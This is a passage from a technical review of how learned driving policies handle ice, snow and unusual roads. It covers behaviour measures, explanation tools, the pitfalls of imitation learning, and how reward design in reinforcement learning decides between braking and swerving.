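Now suppose that type B scenes are the icy ones and make up 1% of the set, so that m is +0.39. If retraining made the policy steer every time on ice, m would rise only to about +0.41, and an engineer watching it could easily miss that the policy's preference on ice had reversed. Measured on the icy scenes alone, m would rise from −0.6 to +1.

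The natural fix is therefore to restrict the set to ice, but this requires finding the scenes and deciding what counts as ice. With only ten scenes, one can shift the average by as much as 0.2. "Steer or brake" may also be the wrong contrast, since a car can do both at once within the friction circle, and the driver in *D'BEAST* had actions that combined the two.

Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that choosing observations can be very difficult. Two policies may both overtake, one pulling out 20 m behind the car ahead and the other 10 m behind. If we measured only at 20 m, we would wrongly conclude that the second policy rarely overtakes. A policy may also act arbitrarily in situations it never reaches by its own driving. For example, one that always slows early for ice never arrives at an icy bend at 25 m/s, so its actions there may reveal little about its habits. Overtaking also takes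 several actions in sequence, which a measure based on a single moment will not capture.

### The highway example

To give other researchers something to work on, the BXRL team rebuilt a simple driving simulator as HighJax. The policy drives on a four-lane highway with fifty other vehicles and chooses among LEFT, RIGHT, FASTER, SLOWER and IDLE. There is no ice or rain. The reward at each step is

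r = −1 (if the car crashes) + 0.4 × speed score + 0.1 × lane score

The speed score rises from 0 at 20 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s, and the lane score rises from 0 in the leftmost lane to 1 in the rightmost.

Over the first million steps of training, the policy learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps it kept right more often and survival had reached 0.85. After that it learned to speed up, and it crashed more. The reward formula explains this without assuming that the policy likes crashes. At any given speed, a crash lowers the reward, but driving at 30 m/s instead of 20 m/s adds 0.4 per step, so the gain from three fast steps exceeds the crash penalty. A crash also ends the drive and forfeits later reward, but crashes were rare enough that driving faster still brought more reward overall.

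The researchers then built a collision measure from six scenes in which an action had led to a crash two steps later, with two scenes each for LEFT, RIGHT and FASTER. The measure is the average probability that the policy repeats the action that led to the crash. They describe the scenes as cherry-picked, and the measure depends heavily on which scenes are chosen, because a policy that crashes in other ways could score close to zero.

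### Three candidate ways of explaining a measure

Once researchers have a number, the next question is why it is high. Rachum and colleagues analyse three existing methods that researchers could adapt to answer this. They don't implement any of them, so there are no results yet on whether the explanations would be right or useful.

*Data attribution* is used to look for the training experiences responsible for a behaviour. Each recorded moment shifts the network's parameters, and the method scores how closely that shift matches the direction that would raise m. Moments with high scores strengthened the behaviour, and an engineer can check what they have in common, perhaps a run of near misses in which braking failed. The scores cover only one round of training at a time. If an early experience made the car drive more slowly, and so changed the situations it later learned from, the method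 would miss that effect.

*SVERL-P* divides the credit among the inputs. It compares policies that can use different subsets of the inputs and calculates how much each input adds on average (its Shapley value). For example, the distance to the car ahead might contribute +0.23 to m. An exact calculation has to cover every subset. There are about a million subsets for 20 inputs, and a camera image has far more inputs than that. The values can be approximated, with some error.

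*COUNTERPOL* searches for the smallest change to the policy that would bring m to a chosen target m\*. It looks for a new policy π′ that minimises

|m(π′) − m\*| + k · D(π, π′)

where D measures how far the action probabilities have moved from those of the original policy and k sets how much that counts. The answer might be that reducing the collision measure from 0.7 to 0.1 requires less FASTER and more SLOWER when a car is close ahead, and almost no change elsewhere. That is a useful thing to know before retraining, though it is closer to a repair plan than to a cause, and several different repairs may be equally small.

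### Watching the policy drive

Before anyone can define a measure, they need some idea of which behaviour to measure. One approach is to show people well-chosen recordings. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced, picks the moments when the choice of action matters most by the policy's own estimate:

importance(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The largest and smallest values are those among all the actions available in situation s. The program plays several simulated runs, keeps the few most important moments, and adds some context before and after each. A variant also avoids including similar clips.

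In the first experiment, 40 people watched clips of pairs of Pac-Man players with different amounts of training and picked the one they wanted to play for them. Their odds of picking the better player were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and about 12 times as high as with the opening stretch of play. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS again did better than random clips, and the variant helped further with the hardest pair. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. On one comparison, people did significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident in their answers.

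The serious weakness of HIGHLIGHTS for bad roads is that it relies on the policy's own Q-values. Amir and Amir point out that a weak agent may not recognise the situations that people would consider important. A driving policy that has never learned that ice matters could assign similar values to braking and steering on ice, and HIGHLIGHTS would then leave those situations out. The clips also don't show how often each situation occurs.

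*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets the viewer choose the clips instead. The viewer uses menus to specify how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between, for example "starts in lane 1 behind a car, ends in lane 4". The system translates this into a logical formula and searches a library of recorded highway runs for matches. In a test with 40 laypeople, around 90% answered correctly on four of six questions about matching queries to clips or descriptions, where guessing would give 25%.

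The task in the second study is closer to what an investigator of a rare driving fault has to do. The researchers built a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then tried to hit other vehicles. Thirteen graduate students had to find the trigger, eight using ASQ-IT and five using HIGHLIGHTS. Four of the eight named it exactly in their final answer, against one of the five. The HIGHLIGHTS group had started with better guesses. Four of the five included the right trigger among their first hypotheses, but three of those four later dropped it for a vaguer one. They couldn't call up the clips that would have tested it. One said that even a hundred videos would not help "because I need to refute". The groups were small and one of the researchers was in the room for every session, so the scores are weak evidence. The complaint is more persuasive,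 because people given a fixed set of clips can't test a hypothesis if the rule used to select the clips left out the situations they need to see.

ASQ-IT has a similar limit at an earlier step. It can only find runs in its library, and users can only search by properties that an expert has defined. Users asked to search by speed and distance, which the highway menus didn't include. To search for driving on ice, they would need icy runs in the library and a label for ice.

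*Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (Gros, Groß and colleagues) uses a grid world where some cells are icy and may make the car slide in a random direction. Its tool marks each place on the map where the car crashed or came within a few steps of crashing. A user can open a single run and see where the policy's chosen action would have taken the car, where the car ended up, and whether a slide caused the difference. This helps to separate planning errors from control errors.

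In a test with 68 students, half used the full tool and half used a plainer version without the speeds, actions or marked danger spots. When the students classified given situations, for instance as an avoidable accident or one caused by a slide, the full tool's advantage was not statistically significant. When they had to find such situations themselves, those with the full tool gave about 15% more correct answers and explained 90% of them accurately, and this advantage was significant at the 99% level. The tool can point out every slide because the simulator records which cells are icy and when they affect the car. Adding the same marks to recordings from a real road would require a reliable estimate of grip.

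## How does learning from human driving shape what a car does on a bad road?

When a policy learns only by imitation, its behaviour on snow depends partly on what drivers did there and partly on how training condenses millions of recordings into one set of parameters. For reasons mostly unrelated to ice, the policy might handle ice badly even if every recorded driver had handled it well.

### Behaviour cloning

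The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, trace back to 1964. For each recorded scene, an error measure compares the action or path that the network predicts with what the driver did. The software then works out, for each of the network's parameters, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it:

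θ ← θ − η · ∇loss(π_θ(o), a)

Here ∇loss lists how sensitive the error is to each parameter, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Training repeats this update over the whole set of recordings, usually many times.

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a study from Waymo and Google, divided the possible commands into 217 combinations of steering and acceleration. Its behaviour-cloning network gave each combination a probability, and the error was −log p, where p was the probability of the combination the driver had chosen. The error is about 0.7 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 1%.

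The logs recorded how the car moved rather than the driver's commands, so the researchers calculated which commands would have produced that motion. Their vehicle model has no tyre slip, so this calculation would be wrong on ice. If a car slid straight ahead with its front wheels turned, the training data would show a driver who wasn't steering.

### Rare weather barely moves the average

Suppose that snow makes up 0.1% of the clips and that the error starts at L on every kind of road. If the error on snow doubles, the average becomes

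0.999L + 0.001 × 2L = 1.001L

This is a rise of 0.1%, which a developer watching the average would probably miss. Training can also increase the error on snow while reducing it on other clips. A change that halved the error on snow but raised it by 0.1% on all other clips would raise the average, so training would move the network away from that change. Rarity can do less harm than this, because what a network learns from wet roads or slow traffic may also apply to snow.

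The 0.1% is plausible. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.4 million miles of Waymo's driving logs to build *WOD-E2E*, a public dataset of rare events. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers accepted about 30% of that, or 0.03% of the total. Flooded roads fall under "Foreign Object Debris", a category that also covers animals, furniture and roadside fires. None of the eleven categories is specifically for snow or ice. Datasets of rare events can also be dominated by a few kinds of event. Roadworks, for example, make up a large share of *nuReasoning* (2026).

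Training more on hard scenes helps, but a policy also needs plenty of ordinary driving, so a developer can't solve the problem by training on snow alone. Lu and colleagues ranked 10-second segments by how likely an existing Waymo planner was to crash or nearly crash in them. A policy trained by behaviour cloning on all the data failed, by hitting something or leaving the road, in 9.7% of the hardest 1% of test segments. Training on only the hardest 10% of the data lowered this rate to 5.8%. Training on only the hardest 1% lowered it only to 7.7%, and raised the failure rate on the full test set from 4.4% to 6.9%.

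### Two good choices can average to a bad one

Half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle 2 m to the left and half pass it 2 m to the right. If the network has to predict a single sideways position y, with left positive, its average squared error is

½(y − 2)² + ½(y + 2)² = y² + 4

The error is smallest, at 4, when y = 0, which takes the car straight into the obstacle. Passing correctly on either side gives an error of 8.

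The same arithmetic applies to speed. If half the drivers stop at floodwater and half roll through at 8 m/s, the best single prediction is 4 m/s, a speed none of the drivers chose. The car would slow but not stop. That matches the wording of Waymo's recall report, but no public evidence shows that averaging caused the defect.

Many current planners avoid the problem by producing several candidate paths. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) describes one such planner, DrivoR, which proposes paths from 64 learned starting points. Training for such planners often corrects only the candidate closest to what the driver did, so one candidate can specialise in passing left and another in passing right. Diffusion planners start from random noise and refine it into a path, so repeated runs on the same scene can give either manoeuvre.

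In DrivoR, a second part of the network then scores each candidate path for collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction, time to collision, progress and comfort, and the car takes the path with the highest score. The candidates therefore come from human driving, but a separate formula strongly influences which one the car takes. If that formula relies on a simulated car with good grip, a swerve that would fail on ice can still score well. If a diffusion planner generates only one path, random sampling determines which path the car takes.

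Having several candidate paths does not guarantee a sensible result. For *WOD-E2E*, human experts rated three possible paths in each scene from 0 to 10. A model's path gets the rating of the path it matches, minus a deduction that grows with distance from that path, and the score cannot fall below 4. In one example, the experts rated both staying in lane and changing lane, but the model drove fast between the two and got the minimum. The usual measure, distance from the one path the car actually took, often misses such failures. Across 19 submitted models, Xu and colleagues found only a mild link between a small distance error and a good expert score.

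### Cues that work only in the recordings

De Haan and colleagues describe a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the network can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore pedestrians. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake. This is called causal confusion, because the policy relies on something that accompanies the driver's action but does not cause it. The same kind of network drives well if the dashboard is masked.

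The car's own past motion is a similar cue. If the driver brakes once in a 10-second clip of 100 frames, the rule "do what you did in the last frame" is wrong only when braking starts and when it ends, so it is about 98% accurate. A car that follows this rule on the road will never begin to brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

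De Haan and colleagues also reproduce an experiment by another team, which trained policies in the video game GTA V with and without the car's past positions. The policy given past positions predicted recorded driving better but needed more than twice as many interventions when it drove.

Ice may make a policy more likely to rely on this cue. A driver who feels the steering go light slows down. The recording contains the lower speed but usually not the feeling, so the car's own low speed may be the best sign of ice available to the network. A car that reaches the ice at 15 m/s has the speed history of a car on dry asphalt, so the policy may not slow down. This is an inference from the mechanism, not the result of a test on ice.

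Current models still depend heavily on the car's own speed. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that also writes out its reasoning. On 120 recorded clips, removing the car's motion history changed the planned forward distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Some of this dependence is reasonable, since any feasible path has to start at the car's current speed. Removing the history also gives the network an input unlike its training data, which may exaggerate the effect.

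The closed-loop results are harder to dismiss. When Cercola and colleagues placed a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead in 24 reconstructed scenes, the share of runs with a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five, although at the relevant moments braking at 1.4 m/s² or less would have stopped the car in time. Dry asphalt easily allows that, but ice with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.1 allows only about 1 m/s², so the car would have to start braking sooner there.

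The cameras still matter. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that the same model's paths depend mainly on vision and motion history together. In *Bridging Past and Future* (2025), blank images raised another planner's average path error from 0.59 m to 2.76 m.

A planner can also score well without seeing today's weather. Löwens and colleagues replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored memories of earlier drives past the same spot. These can contain the road layout and the usual level of traffic, but not the current traffic or weather. On NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark made from real recordings, the score fell only from 93.7 to 91.1, whereas it was 72.9 with neither cameras nor memories. The drop was much larger on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator. A high NAVSIM score is therefore little evidence that a planner would detect snow.

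### Small errors lead to places nobody recorded

When a cloned policy drives, its small errors take it away from the situations in the recordings. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) points out that these errors can compound.

Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake each time. If it always recovers immediately, it makes 0.06 bad decisions per minute on average. In the worst case, one mistake takes it somewhere so unfamiliar that every later decision is bad too. If ε is the chance of a mistake, the expected number of bad decisions over T steps is then about εT²/2, or 18 in the first minute (T = 600). Most driving is closer to the first case, because a car that drifts 10 cm can usually steer back.

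When a policy imitates human driving, a small error is more likely to make the car slide on a road with low grip. On a bend of 50 m radius, the limit is about 20 m/s on dry asphalt and 7 m/s on ice. If human drivers take the bend at 12 m/s in the dry and 6.5 m/s on ice, a policy that drives 1 m/s faster than they do still has plenty of grip in the dry but slides on the ice. It may not have learned how to recover, because few ordinary recordings show a car travelling sideways, and those that do may not show a good recovery.

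A known remedy is to let the policy drive and ask an expert what to do in the situations it reaches. De Haan and colleagues point out that it may not be possible to put a human driver into dangerous situations for this. Simulation is safer. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) created dangerous traffic scenes aimed at the weaknesses of two planners, then retrained the planners. In closed-loop tests, collision rates fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for the first planner and from 37.5% to 19.2% for the second. Dangerous scenes not aimed at a particular planner helped only the first.

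Tests on recorded driving, like training on it, don't show how a policy's own actions change what happens next. In *Bridging Past and Future*, the planner UniAD had an average path error of 0.73 m on recorded driving and succeeded on 16% of closed-loop routes, while DriveAdapter had a larger error of 1.01 m but succeeded on 33%. DriveAdapter also learned from an expert's internal features, so the comparison isn't like for like. Learned policies can also get the timing wrong. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and examined 35 front collisions for which the human driver's timing was known. In 31 of them the policy was ahead of the human, by a median of 2 seconds. The paper's added rules about pace and minimum speed may have contributed.

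### What recordings of bad weather leave out

In naturalistic driving studies, ordinary people drive as usual with recording equipment in their cars. From the large US study SHRP2, researchers first extracted 50 trips in heavy rain and 100 matching trips in clear weather, then 3,313 more from six states, covering rain, snow and fog. One analysis of such trips found that rain made drivers 55% more likely to slow down. The evidence on following gaps is weaker, because when researchers fitted a standard car-following model to trips in rain, snow and fog, the fitted values showed few conclusive differences from clear weather.

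Even drivers who slow down may not slow down enough. If the friction coefficient μ falls from 0.8 to 0.3, a driver has to cut speed by 39% to keep the same braking distance. A driver who slows by only 20% needs 1.7 times the distance, and so will a policy that copies this driver perfectly. The policy will also copy speeds that were too fast for snow but caused no crash by luck, because recordings of such driving usually end without a crash.

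The people in the recordings are also not a representative sample, because some cautious people don't drive in a storm at all. Drivers react differently to bad weather, and FHWA's *Empirical Studies on Traffic Flow in Inclement Weather*, a review for the US road agency, suggests separate profiles for aggressive, moderate and cautious drivers.

For example, suppose that 50 of 100 drivers would take a snowy road at 8 m/s and the other 50 at 14 m/s, an average of 11 m/s. If 40 of the slower drivers stay at home but only 10 of the faster ones do, the average speed in the recordings is 12.8 m/s. Nobody has changed how they drive, but the policy learns from a bolder group. Recordings from a company's own fleet could have the opposite bias if the company tells its test drivers to be careful.

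Recordings of driving in one place may not suit another. FHWA notes that many studies of driving in bad weather come from northern Europe, where driving habits and road layouts probably differ from those in the United States. Lu and colleagues used 100,000 miles of driving from San Francisco, where it almost never snows.

Finally, recordings show what drivers did but not the grip they felt. Two drivers may pass the same white road at different speeds because one has just felt the tyres slip. If the network's observations don't include that slip, its training data pairs the same input with two different speeds. A network that makes a single prediction averages them. One that produces several candidates keeps both, but still cannot tell which one suits the surface.

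### Closed-loop tests in rain and on strange roads

Closed-loop tests of end-to-end models in bad weather have been small. *GSRAIN* (2026) tested UniAD in a simulator built from real recordings, with calibrated rain added to the camera images. When another car cut in 10 m ahead, UniAD avoided it in clear weather and in light rain of 1.2 mm per hour, but hit it at 8.5 and 12 mm per hour. It generally kept a higher speed in rain than in clear weather. When it approached a stationary car from 40 m away, it didn't collide at any rain level, though it reacted later.

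The test covered eight scenarios, and the cut-in was nearly a crash even in clear weather, when the time to collision fell to 0.11 seconds. The rain affected only what the cameras saw, not the car's grip on the road.

Other tests address the question only indirectly. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested five models with severe random noise in their camera images. One of them, TransFuser++, had collisions on 70% of the routes, and on 40% when it adapted its parameters while driving. But the test used only ten routes, and random noise differs from fog. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) uses real fog, rain and snow, and found that vision-language models consistently did worse in them, but it tests how well the models understand a scene, not how well they drive.

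*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes planned drives in a real car with raindrops or mud on the windscreen, glare and wet roads, with three runs per condition. Three runs can reveal only large effects, because a system that fails 20% of the time has about an even chance of passing all three.

The best-controlled recent evidence concerns strange obstacles rather than weather. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) presents 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something the models have not met in training, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian. Across seven learned models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the familiar routes. SimLingo, which builds on a vision-language model, fell from 79% to 55%. The researchers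 also extended a rule-based driver, which has access to the simulator's own data, to cover the new scenes. It still succeeded on 95% of the unfamiliar routes, so they were passable.

The scenario in *Fail2Drive* most like floodwater is a road completely blocked by trucks, vans or hay bales, where the car should stop and wait. The four strongest models had trouble with this. PlanT 2.0 lost about 70% of its combined score, even though it receives the exact position of every object. In one case, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in its way but still planned to drive at full speed. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute these failures to habits that suit the standard CARLA scenes, where drivers rarely demonstrate a full stop at a road with no way round. Human recordings probably contain few such stops either.

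### Adding rewards to imitation

By 2022 the weaknesses of pure imitation were familiar, and Lu and colleagues tried to repair them by adding reinforcement learning. Their policy maximises

expected sum of γᵗrₜ + λ · average of log π(a | o) over the recordings

The first term is the reward from simulated driving, and the second is behaviour cloning, weighted by λ. Both terms guide the policy where recordings are plentiful, but mainly the reward guides it where they are scarce. The reward only penalised coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge, and the policy learned everything else by imitation.

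The table gives the results after training on the hardest tenth of the data. In closed-loop imitation, the policy drives in simulation and learns to end up in the same situations as human drivers, which reduces compounding errors.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
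| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Behaviour cloning + reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The combined policy failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation and 55% less often than behaviour cloning on the hardest segments. On the full set, it was no better than closed-loop imitation and travelled less distance. Some of its failures may be due to the simulator, where other vehicles replayed their recorded motion and could not react. In 15 of 40 sampled failures, another road user hit the simulated car after it had departed from the recording. The simulated car could not skid, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about driving on ice.

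Later systems rely less on imitating human drivers. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes further training an imitation-trained model in a learned simulator. *DriveZero* (2026) trains a teacher policy by reinforcement learning from a random start, in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once, and uses recordings only to set up scenes and destinations. A camera-based policy then learns from the teacher. Training the teacher without imitation avoids copying drivers' bad habits on snow, but it also loses whatever drivers know about snow that the simulator leaves out.

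Training with rewards doesn't always make a policy more cautious. In two example scenes from *SimWAM* (2026), the imitation-trained model crept forward, while the version with added reinforcement learning drove on more decisively. By contrast, Lu and colleagues' policy, which combined the two methods, travelled less far than policies trained only by imitation. Its reward did not include progress. When they added a small reward for progress, the car went significantly further without a major loss of safety, but a large one made its performance worse.

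## How do rewards make one manoeuvre win over another?

Reward functions mostly give or take away points for outcomes such as progress and crashes, and training makes the manoeuvres that earned more points more likely. On a slippery road, where every option may be bad, small differences in those points can determine what the car does.

### From points to probabilities

The return of a drive, G, is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted by the factor γ. The same policy can get different returns on the same road, because other drivers behave differently each time and the tyres may or may not grip. The goal of training is therefore to maximise the expected return, J(π) = E[G], the average return over all the drives the policy π could produce, weighted by their probabilities.

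Let V(s) be the average of the values Q(s, a) over the actions the policy might take in situation s. The difference between an action's value and this average is its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Policy-gradient methods estimate A from simulated drives and then change the network's parameters θ:

θ ← θ + η · A(s, a) · ∇log π_θ(a | o)

The last factor is the direction in which a small change in θ makes action a more likely. The update moves θ in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, so actions that did better than expected become more common. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular version of this method, also limits how much one update can change the probabilities.

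### Brake or swerve

A car travelling at 15 m/s sees an obstacle 30 m ahead on snow with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.3. It needs 38 m to stop, so even under full braking it hits the obstacle at

√(v² − 2μgd) = √(225 − 177) ≈ 7 m/s

The car could instead keep its speed and steer. In the 2 s before it reaches the obstacle, it can move at most μgt²/4 ≈ 2.9 m sideways, which is enough if it needs to move 2 m. But suppose that the car loses control in the swerve with probability p, and then hits the obstacle at the full 15 m/s.

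If the reward subtracts C points for every crash, braking scores −C and swerving scores −pC on average, so swerving wins for any p below 1, even 0.99. If it instead subtracts kv² points, in proportion to the car's kinetic energy, braking scores −48k and swerving scores −225pk on average. Swerving then wins only if p is below 48/225, or about 0.21.

At p = 0.4, a different manoeuvre scores higher under each reward. The table shows the scores, assuming both rewards deduct 10 points for a crash at 15 m/s.

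| Crash penalty | Brake | Swerve | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | −10 | −4 | Swerve |
| Speed squared | −2.2 | −4 | Brake |

Suppose an untrained policy picks each manoeuvre half the time. Under the flat penalty its average score is −7, so swerving has an advantage of +3 and braking −3. A single swerve scores either 0 or −10, so some updates make swerving less likely, but on average they make it more likely. Under the speed-squared penalty the average score is −3.1, and braking has an advantage of +0.9. After enough updates, the policy trained with the flat penalty almost always swerves and the one trained with the speed-squared penalty almost always brakes, although the network, road and training method are the same.

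The speed-squared penalty is more sensible, because a crash at 25 km/h is much less dangerous than one at 54 km/h. But this penalty is proportional to kinetic energy, which is only a rough guide to injury. The harm also depends greatly on whether the car hits a parked lorry or a person.

The example simplifies by treating the car as a point, allowing no reaction time and assuming the road alongside is empty. A car that loses control would also normally lose some speed before it hit anything. The probability p would depend on the manoeuvre. Moving 2 m in 2 s takes 68% of the available grip, and a sharper swerve would be riskier. Braking first and then steering might beat both options. The policy can learn the right p only if it trains on snow and can detect when it is on snow.

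Published rewards treat crash speed in different ways. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) gives a 3.2-second stretch of driving −5 if it contains a collision at any speed. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) deducts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for leaving the road. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) uses a penalty proportional to 1 + 0.1v, where v is the crash speed. LeTS-Drive, an older system, deducted 1000(v² + 0.5), according to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021).

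| Crash penalty | Swerving wins if p is below |
|---|---|
| Flat (*Beyond Policy Support*) | 1 |
| 1 + 0.1v (Sisask and colleagues) | 0.68 |
| 10 for a vehicle, 15 if the failed swerve leaves the road (*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*) | 0.67 |
| v² + 0.5 (LeTS-Drive) | 0.22 |

These thresholds leave out every term in each reward except the crash penalties. Waymo and Tesla also use rewards in training, but neither appears to have published its crash penalty.

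### Why tuning on dry roads hides the difference

On dry asphalt with μ = 0.8, the same car stops in 14 m, before reaching the obstacle. Braking then incurs no penalty under either reward, so both favour it whenever a swerve carries any risk. A designer could test the two policies on thousands of obstacles like this one on dry roads and see no difference.

| μ | Full braking | Largest sideways shift in 2 s | Can the rewards favour opposite manoeuvres? |
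|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | stops after 14 m | 7.8 m | No |
| 0.5 | stops after 23 m | 4.9 m | No |
| 0.3 | hits at 7 m/s | 2.9 m | Yes |
| 0.1 | hits at 13 m/s | 1.0 m | No, because the swerve also hits |

At this speed and distance, the rewards can favour opposite manoeuvres only if μ is between about 0.20 and 0.38. Tests on dry asphalt, wet asphalt and ice could all miss this range. Other speeds and distances move it, so a few fixed tests won't reliably find it. The flat penalty has a different fault on ice, because a crash at 13 m/s is penalised as much as one at 15 m/s, so braking doesn't improve the policy's score.

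When Knox and colleagues asked research teams how they had chosen their reward formulas, all eight that answered had adjusted them by trial and error until the policy drove satisfactorily. The paper warns that a reward tuned this way may suit only the conditions in which it was tuned.

### Discounting, progress and comfort

Discounting barely changes the last-moment choice between braking and swerving. The braking car crashes after 2.7 s and the swerving car after 2 s, so a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per tenth of a second makes the braking crash count slightly less. The threshold falls from 1 to 0.93 with a flat crash penalty, and from 0.22 to 0.20 with a speed-squared penalty.

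Discounting matters far more for the decision to slow down earlier. At 13 m/s the car could have stopped within 30 m, so the best response was to slow to that speed before the obstacle came into view. Slowing reduces progress immediately, while the crash it prevents is discounted. With steps of a tenth of a second, a crash 10 s away counts for 37% of its penalty at γ = 0.99, but only 0.003% at γ = 0.9. CIRL, a 2018 system in Knox and colleagues' review, used γ = 0.9 with steps of that length, and a policy trained this way has almost no incentive to slow down 10 s before a hazard.

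Rewards for progress can reverse the choice, especially if a crash ends the drive. Suppose the rest of the drive is worth 5 points. Braking still scores −2.2 under the speed-squared penalty, because the car crashes and never earns those points. Swerving at p = 0.4 now scores 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1, so it wins, although the crash penalty hasn't changed. If the simulator let the car drive on after a crash, both options would earn the 5 points and braking would win again.

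Many simulators end the drive after a crash. In *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the simulator removes crashed cars, so the collision penalty applies only once. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on this early ending to penalise crashes. Its policy earns up to 100 points for completing a route, with reductions for lesser faults such as speeding. A crash deducts 1 point and ends the drive, so the policy also misses the points for the rest of the route. The penalty for crashing halfway is therefore effectively flat, at about 51 points whatever the car's speed.

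A penalty for time on the road can make crashing score better than waiting if the crash penalty is too small. LeTS-Drive deducted 0.1 points every tenth of a second, so a car that waited for 10 s lost 10 points. Crashing lost it at least 500, far more than the wait. If the crash penalty were only 10, a car facing a long wait at floodwater would score better by crashing, because that would end the drive and stop the deductions.

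Comfort penalties are usually small compared with the crash penalty, but they can change a close decision. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists penalties for jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) and for jittery steering or throttle. If the swerve loses 1 extra point for jerk, the speed-squared threshold falls from 0.22 to about 0.12, while the flat threshold falls only to 0.9. Sisask and colleagues penalise any acceleration above 3 m/s². On snow with μ = 0.3, the tyres can't produce more than 2.94 m/s², so the penalty would never apply in the conditions where harsh braking is most dangerous.

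The choice also depends on how the reward ranks hitting a car against leaving the road, and published rewards disagree. In one part of the reward in *CRAFT* (2026), the penalty is 5 points for a collision and 0.5 for leaving the road. *Beyond Policy Support* gives the same −5 for a collision and for going more than half a metre off the drivable area. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* penalises leaving the road more than hitting a vehicle. If the only way round a stopped car is over a snowy verge, the first of these penalties favour the verge, the second favour neither option, and the third favour hitting the car. All three penalise leaving the road equally whether the verge is flat grass or a ditch.

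### Averages and worst cases

Expected return treats a 40% chance of losing 10 points as equal to a certain loss of 4. A designer who cares more about the worst outcomes can use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) predicts a whole distribution of returns for each action and picks the action with the best CVaR. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead maximises the ordinary reward while keeping the CVaR of a separate safety cost under a limit.

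If 5% of swerves fail, the average swerve scores −0.5, much better than braking at −2.2 under the speed-squared penalty. But with α = 0.1, only the worst tenth of swerves count. Half of those end in a crash, so their average is −5 and braking wins. The failure probability p above which braking wins falls from 0.22 to about 0.02.

Even a cautious objective such as CVaR never favours braking under the flat penalty, because that penalty ignores how hard the car hits. Braking always scores −10, and the worst swerves score no lower. The two options tie if p is 0.1 or more, and swerving wins if p is below 0.1.

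Some planners apply the same idea when they choose among candidate paths. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) predicts how several possible futures would turn out for each path and scores the path by

mean − λ₁ · (mean − CVaR) − λ₂ · σ

where σ measures how much the results vary between futures. Suppose that a swerve crashes in one of ten futures. Its mean is −1, and the average of its two worst futures is −5. With λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0 it scores −1 − 0.5 × 4 = −3, so braking wins at −2.2, although the mean alone would favour the swerve.

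The tail is hard to estimate. If a swerve fails 2% of the time, there is a 67% chance that 20 simulated futures contain no failures, and the CVaR will then not reflect the risk of failure. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses extreme value theory, which extrapolates from moderately bad outcomes to very bad ones. This is reasonable if losses grow smoothly, but I expect it to be less reliable on ice, where a tyre can abruptly lose grip. Judging a swerve by its single worst simulated future doesn't solve the problem, because one noisy or very unlikely sample then determines the result, as *RCSP* (2026) points out for robot navigation.

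### What published rewards accepted

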